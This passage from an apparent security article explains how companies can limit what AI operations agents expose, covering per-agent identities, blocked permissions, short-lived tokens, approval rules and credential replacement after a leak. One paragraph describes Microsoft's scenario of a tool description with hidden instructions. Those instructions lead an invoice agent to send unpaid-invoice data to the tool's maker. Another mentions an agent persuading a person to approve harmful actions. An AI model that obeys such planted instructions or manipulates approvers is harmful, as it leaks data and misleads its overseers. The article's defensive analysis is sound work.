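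Filters mostly work by recognising patterns. A detection query published on KQL Search, a site that collects such queries, looks for Amazon access keys, blocks of text marked as private keys, signed tokens, runs of 13 to 16 digits that could be card numbers, and messages with ten or more email addresses. A password that a person made up has no such pattern. A filter can find one in a connection string by the label in front of it, but not in a chat message where an engineer types "it's still the old one, maple1987". The rule for card numbers may also hide a long order number that the engineer is trying to trace.

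Even a good filter leaves gaps. Suppose it catches 95% of secrets and a long investigation prints 20 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

In about two out of three such investigations, an eavesdropper would still get at least one secret. But the filter reduces the expected number of leaked secrets from 20 to one, which makes the clean-up much shorter.

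Redaction can also hide the fault from the agent, for example if a filter blanks out a whole connection string. On the night Harrow's site failed, masking only the password would have left the error visible, because the typo was in the server's name. But if the password itself is wrong, masking it hides the cause.

A better tool for that case would compare the app's password with the correct one and return to the model only whether they match. Each kind of fault needs its own tool, so this is realistic only for the most common ones. For the rest, customers can attach their own checks. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes checkpoints that run before or after a tool call, and those that run after it can block the result. Such a check would protect the live stream only if the service ran it before sending the tool's output to the browser.

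### A separate identity for each agent

Customers can't repair a provider's gateway, but they can limit what their agents have read by the time an attacker gets past it. The first step is to give each agent its own account.

In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and publishing an agent gives it its own identity. Microsoft advises customers to treat the shared identity as having "a broader blast radius" and to publish any agent that needs tighter control. Roles don't carry over, so a newly published agent can't reach anything until someone assigns roles to it. This is inconvenient, but it forces someone to decide what access the agent needs.

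When a published agent uses a tool, Foundry gets the agent's credentials in stages. It logs in with a *blueprint*, a template that governs a class of agents, and gets a token for the particular agent. It exchanges that token for a second one that works with only one service, such as file storage, so an attacker who copied the second token couldn't use it to open the customer's database. The storage service then checks the agent's own roles before responding.

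Compass Security, a company that tests computer systems, examined these identities in 2026 and found that each agent has its own permissions but the credentials belong to the blueprint. Anyone who obtains a blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to act as every agent created from it. Foundry reduces this risk by creating a separate blueprint for each published agent. Elsewhere, if a customer puts ten agents under one blueprint, all ten share its credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for separate permissions and unique keys or certificates for every agent, along with a register of approved agents. Any agent or key missing from the register should get no access.

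### Permissions that Microsoft blocks for agents

Microsoft also refuses to grant these identities some powers. An agent can't become a Global Administrator, who controls a company's entire directory, or a User Administrator, who manages its accounts, and it can't receive custom directory roles. Programs reach directory and office data through Microsoft's Graph interface, where Microsoft blocks agents from certain permissions, including those for changing every user account or every registered application. Even an administrator can't approve these permissions for an agent. Microsoft's reason is that these powers are meant for careful humans, while an agent can carry out a mistake quickly and on a large scale.

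Microsoft's limits on agent privileges are a sensible minimum, but they still allow powerful roles and permissions. Microsoft writes that agents can have only "lower privileged roles", yet its list of more than 80 permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which manage a company's email and shared documents. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, Microsoft's system blocked 97 (about 9%). Most of the rest are presumably harmless, but Compass judged six of the permitted Graph permissions dangerous, and some had much the same effect as blocked ones.

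The blocks matter even less for infrastructure, because they apply to the directory and to programming interfaces such as Graph, while separate Azure roles control servers, databases and networks. Compass found no restriction on giving agent identities those Azure roles, and could make one an Owner, with full control of the resources concerned. Microsoft advises against giving agents the Owner role without a specific administrative need and strong oversight, but leaves the decision to the customer. The blocks may not apply to Azure SRE Agent at all, because Microsoft describes its account as a managed identity, the ordinary kind that many Azure programs use.

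### Credentials that expire

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires quickly. The agencies recommend replacing fixed passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. OWASP's agentic list similarly recommends "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task", as quoted by Descope, a company that sells login software. Microsoft says the tokens for file storage in Azure SRE Agent last an hour.

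A one-hour expiry protects stored threads, like the ones Lovable exposed, better than it protects a live broadcast. A token in an old transcript has probably expired by the time someone finds it, but an eavesdropper on the April stream could have used a leaked token within seconds.

The agent's tokens are also easier to handle because the provider issues them, whereas Harrow's database password was a fixed secret that belonged to the ordering site. If both products supported it, the site could have logged in to the database with a managed identity instead. Its connection string would then have contained no password for the agent, or anyone watching, to read. For a customer worried about the activity record, this change probably helps more than any setting on the agent itself. It doesn't work for every service. An outside payment company, for example, will usually still issue a fixed key.

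Limiting an agent's outgoing network connections helps prevent malicious code or a misled model from sending data out, but it doesn't protect against outsiders who connect to the provider's gateway, because the gateway is meant to send data to people outside the customer's network.

### What a read-only agent still reveals

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. Companies often apply it to agents by letting them read but not write. Azure SRE Agent's Reader level does roughly this, and it protects Harrow's systems from a bad command. It does much less to protect the record, because a Reader agent can still query the logs and repeat whatever the ordering site writes there.

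Microsoft suggests that customers who want read-only access to several resource groups assign the Reader role once, for the whole subscription. This saves time and makes sense if the main danger is an unwanted change, but it's poor advice if it is an outsider reading the agent's activity, because the record of that activity can include every system the broader role adds.

Without access to the logs, the agent would be almost useless for diagnosis. Harrow can keep the most sensitive logs, such as those for payments and staff logins, in a group that the agent doesn't cover. It can also change its programs so that they stop writing passwords to logs. This is slow work, but it helps no matter how someone gets to read the logs.

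In a scenario from Microsoft's incident response team, narrow permissions fail for a different reason. An agent that helps with invoices uses an outside tool to check bank details. The tool's maker adds hidden instructions to the tool's description, which the model reads. When an analyst later asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary to the tool. The analyst is entitled to see the invoices and the company has approved the tool, so the agent exceeds no permission. Microsoft concludes that companies need "least agency, not just least privilege", meaning that they should also restrict what an agent may do without asking.

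### What approval prompts cost

Samaddar's agent waited six minutes for one approval during a planned demonstration. With the same wait for each of ten separate reads, approvals alone would have taken an hour while customers looked at an error page. Because of this delay, services usually allow reads without approval, so approvals don't keep secrets out of the record.

Microsoft lets customers of Azure SRE Agent allow a tool, deny it or require confirmation before it runs. Customers can also give an on-call engineer a temporary exemption within one thread. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes the same three choices and sorts tools into those that read, write and delete. These categories are too coarse to rely on alone, because a tool that reads a list of passwords falls into the same category as one that reads a graph of processor load.

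Approval prompts also use up people's attention. Somebody who has approved eight harmless restarts is unlikely to study the ninth request closely, especially late at night. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include a related problem in OWASP's list, in which an agent's confident, polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend ranking actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be undone, and requiring approval for the worst. They add that people, never the agent, should decide which actions require approval.

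On-behalf-of access makes each approval more consequential because the administrators who can grant it often have more access to Azure than the agent does. An administrator who approves one restart may lend the agent much more access than the restart needs, so it's worth having an approver with modest Azure permissions.

### One agent for one web app

Harrow sets up its operations agent again, this time for the ordering site alone. It puts the site, its database and their logs in one resource group and gives the agent the Reader level on that group. The agent can't read payroll or marketing, which are in other groups.

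The agent's audit log goes in its own resource group. If it stayed with the site's logs, the agent's log-reading role would probably let it read its own old records, including any password it had printed months before. People's access needs the same care. Microsoft notes that anyone with one of several common reader roles on a whole resource group can open an agent's traces. Harrow gives such a role on the audit group to two people in security.

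Five on-call engineers become Standard Users and two managers become Administrators. The company's auditor asks for the Reader role, but that role gives access to every thread, so Harrow sends copies of the relevant threads instead.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Query logs and performance figures | Allow | An investigation may need dozens of queries |
| List the site's settings | Ask | The output can contain passwords |
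| Restart the site or change a setting | Ask an administrator, who lends permissions | Shoppers will notice a mistake |
| Send email or post in a chat channel | Ask | It copies findings to another place |
| Delete data or change anyone's role | Deny | The agent's job never requires it |

In June the provider announces that outsiders could have watched the agent between 1 and 20 May. Harrow searches the audit log and the stored threads for those dates and makes a list.

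| Found in the record | What it gives an intruder | What Harrow does |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment credential, in a command's output | The ability to publish new code on the site | Replaces it first, then compares the running code with the approved version |
| Database password, in the site's settings | Orders, names and addresses | Replaces it next and checks for unusual logins |
| Payment company's key, in the same settings | The ability to issue refunds | Replaces it the same day and reviews refunds since 1 May |
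| Storage key, in a logged error | Product photos | Replaces it that week |
| One-hour storage token | Nothing any more | Checks what happened in storage during that hour |
| Shoppers' addresses, in the logs | The addresses | Can't replace them, so considers whom to notify |

Replacing the database password before revoking publishing access might achieve nothing, because someone who can still publish code on the site could make it reveal the new password.

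Replacing a password can also cause the kind of outage the agent is meant to fix. A Microsoft post about failures that ordinary alerts miss uses a routine change of a cache's password as its example. The safest method is to create a second credential, move every program to it, confirm that they all work, and only then switch off the old one. But some systems don't accept two credentials at once, and nobody may remember every program that uses the old one. A company that has practised the replacement can finish it in an afternoon, but one that hasn't may be tempted to skip it and assume that the leak probably didn't matter.

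Afterwards, Harrow changes the site to log in to the database with a managed identity. Harrow also moves the payment key to a vault, a separate store for secrets, and leaves only a pointer in the settings, so the next list should be shorter.

### Which controls would have stopped which flaws

The provider is responsible for the first six controls in this table, and the customer is mainly responsible for the others. "Prevented" means the control would have stopped the unwanted access, and "limited" means it would have reduced the harm or the clean-up work. The ratings are judgements based on the published accounts of each case.

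| Control | Azure SRE Agent, April (no right to watch) | ServiceNow (false identity) | Lovable (other users' projects) | Dialogflow CX (shared runtime) | Vertex AI and AgentCore (broad permissions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify who is calling | No effect | Prevented | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Check tenant, role and item requested | Prevented | No effect | Prevented | No effect | No effect |
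| Send events only to entitled people | Prevented | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Give each agent its own runtime | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevented | No effect |
| Remove secrets before streaming or storing | Limited | No effect | Limited | No effect | Limited |
| Log every reader | Limited | No effect | Limited | No effect | Limited |
| Separate identities with narrow roles | Limited | Limited | No effect | No effect | Prevented |
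| Short-lived credentials | Limited | No effect | Limited | No effect | No effect |
| On-behalf-of access with approval | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited |
| Limit outgoing connections | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited | No effect |
| Replace secrets afterwards | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |

Some of these ratings arise because ServiceNow's software mistook the caller for an administrator. Checking roles therefore wouldn't have helped, approval failed, and a log of readers would have shown the administrator's name. Narrow roles would still have kept the example agent from creating a new administrator.

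In the last column, separate identities alone would have been enough only on Vertex AI, because AgentCore's agents already had them. Short-lived credentials would not have helped in either case, because malicious code inside an agent can request a new token when the old one expires.

None of the customer controls in the table would have prevented any of the first four flaws, although ServiceNow's customers could have reduced their risk by requiring a second factor when the chatbot linked accounts. Customers have more influence before they buy, when they can ask a provider whether they'll be able to see who has read an agent's record, and whether its automated tests try to read that record from another tenant and from an account without a role.

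### What official bodies advise

CISA (2026) announced the agencies' joint guidance on 1 May, a month after Microsoft disclosed the April flaw. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Read literally, that rules out an agent that reads production logs and restarts servers, which is the job Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent to do. The agencies also describe agents as increasingly common in critical infrastructure, so they presumably don't expect everyone to comply. Their advice to start small and add access and autonomy in stages is easier to follow. Harrow could run the agent for a month on a test copy of the ordering site, with invented customers and passwords that don't work anywhere else.

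The agencies want comprehensive logs of prompts, tool calls, internal reasoning and decisions. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for logging and live monitoring, along with ways to halt an agent. This is good advice for catching a misbehaving agent, but it also makes the activity record larger and more valuable to steal. The agencies focus much more on keeping agents from altering their logs than on deciding which people may read them. Anyone who follows the logging guidance should add the redaction and reader checks themselves.

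OWASP's list of ten risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, has a similar emphasis. Most entries concern agents that attackers mislead, corrupt or turn against their owners, and the list also covers agents that go wrong without an attacker. The closest entry to the flaws described here is "Identity & Privilege Abuse", which Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate with leaked credentials that let agents act far beyond their intended scope. No entry fits well when an outsider watches an agent that is working properly. A team that wants to prevent the April flaw would learn more from OWASP's older list for APIs, which ranks missing object-level authorization checks first.

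In February, the US standards institute NIST published a draft proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), for a project on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project, if it goes ahead, would build working examples from commercial products and turn them into a practical guide. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The talk covered those responses and NIST's next steps, so companies deploying agents now will have to choose their controls before any such guide exists.
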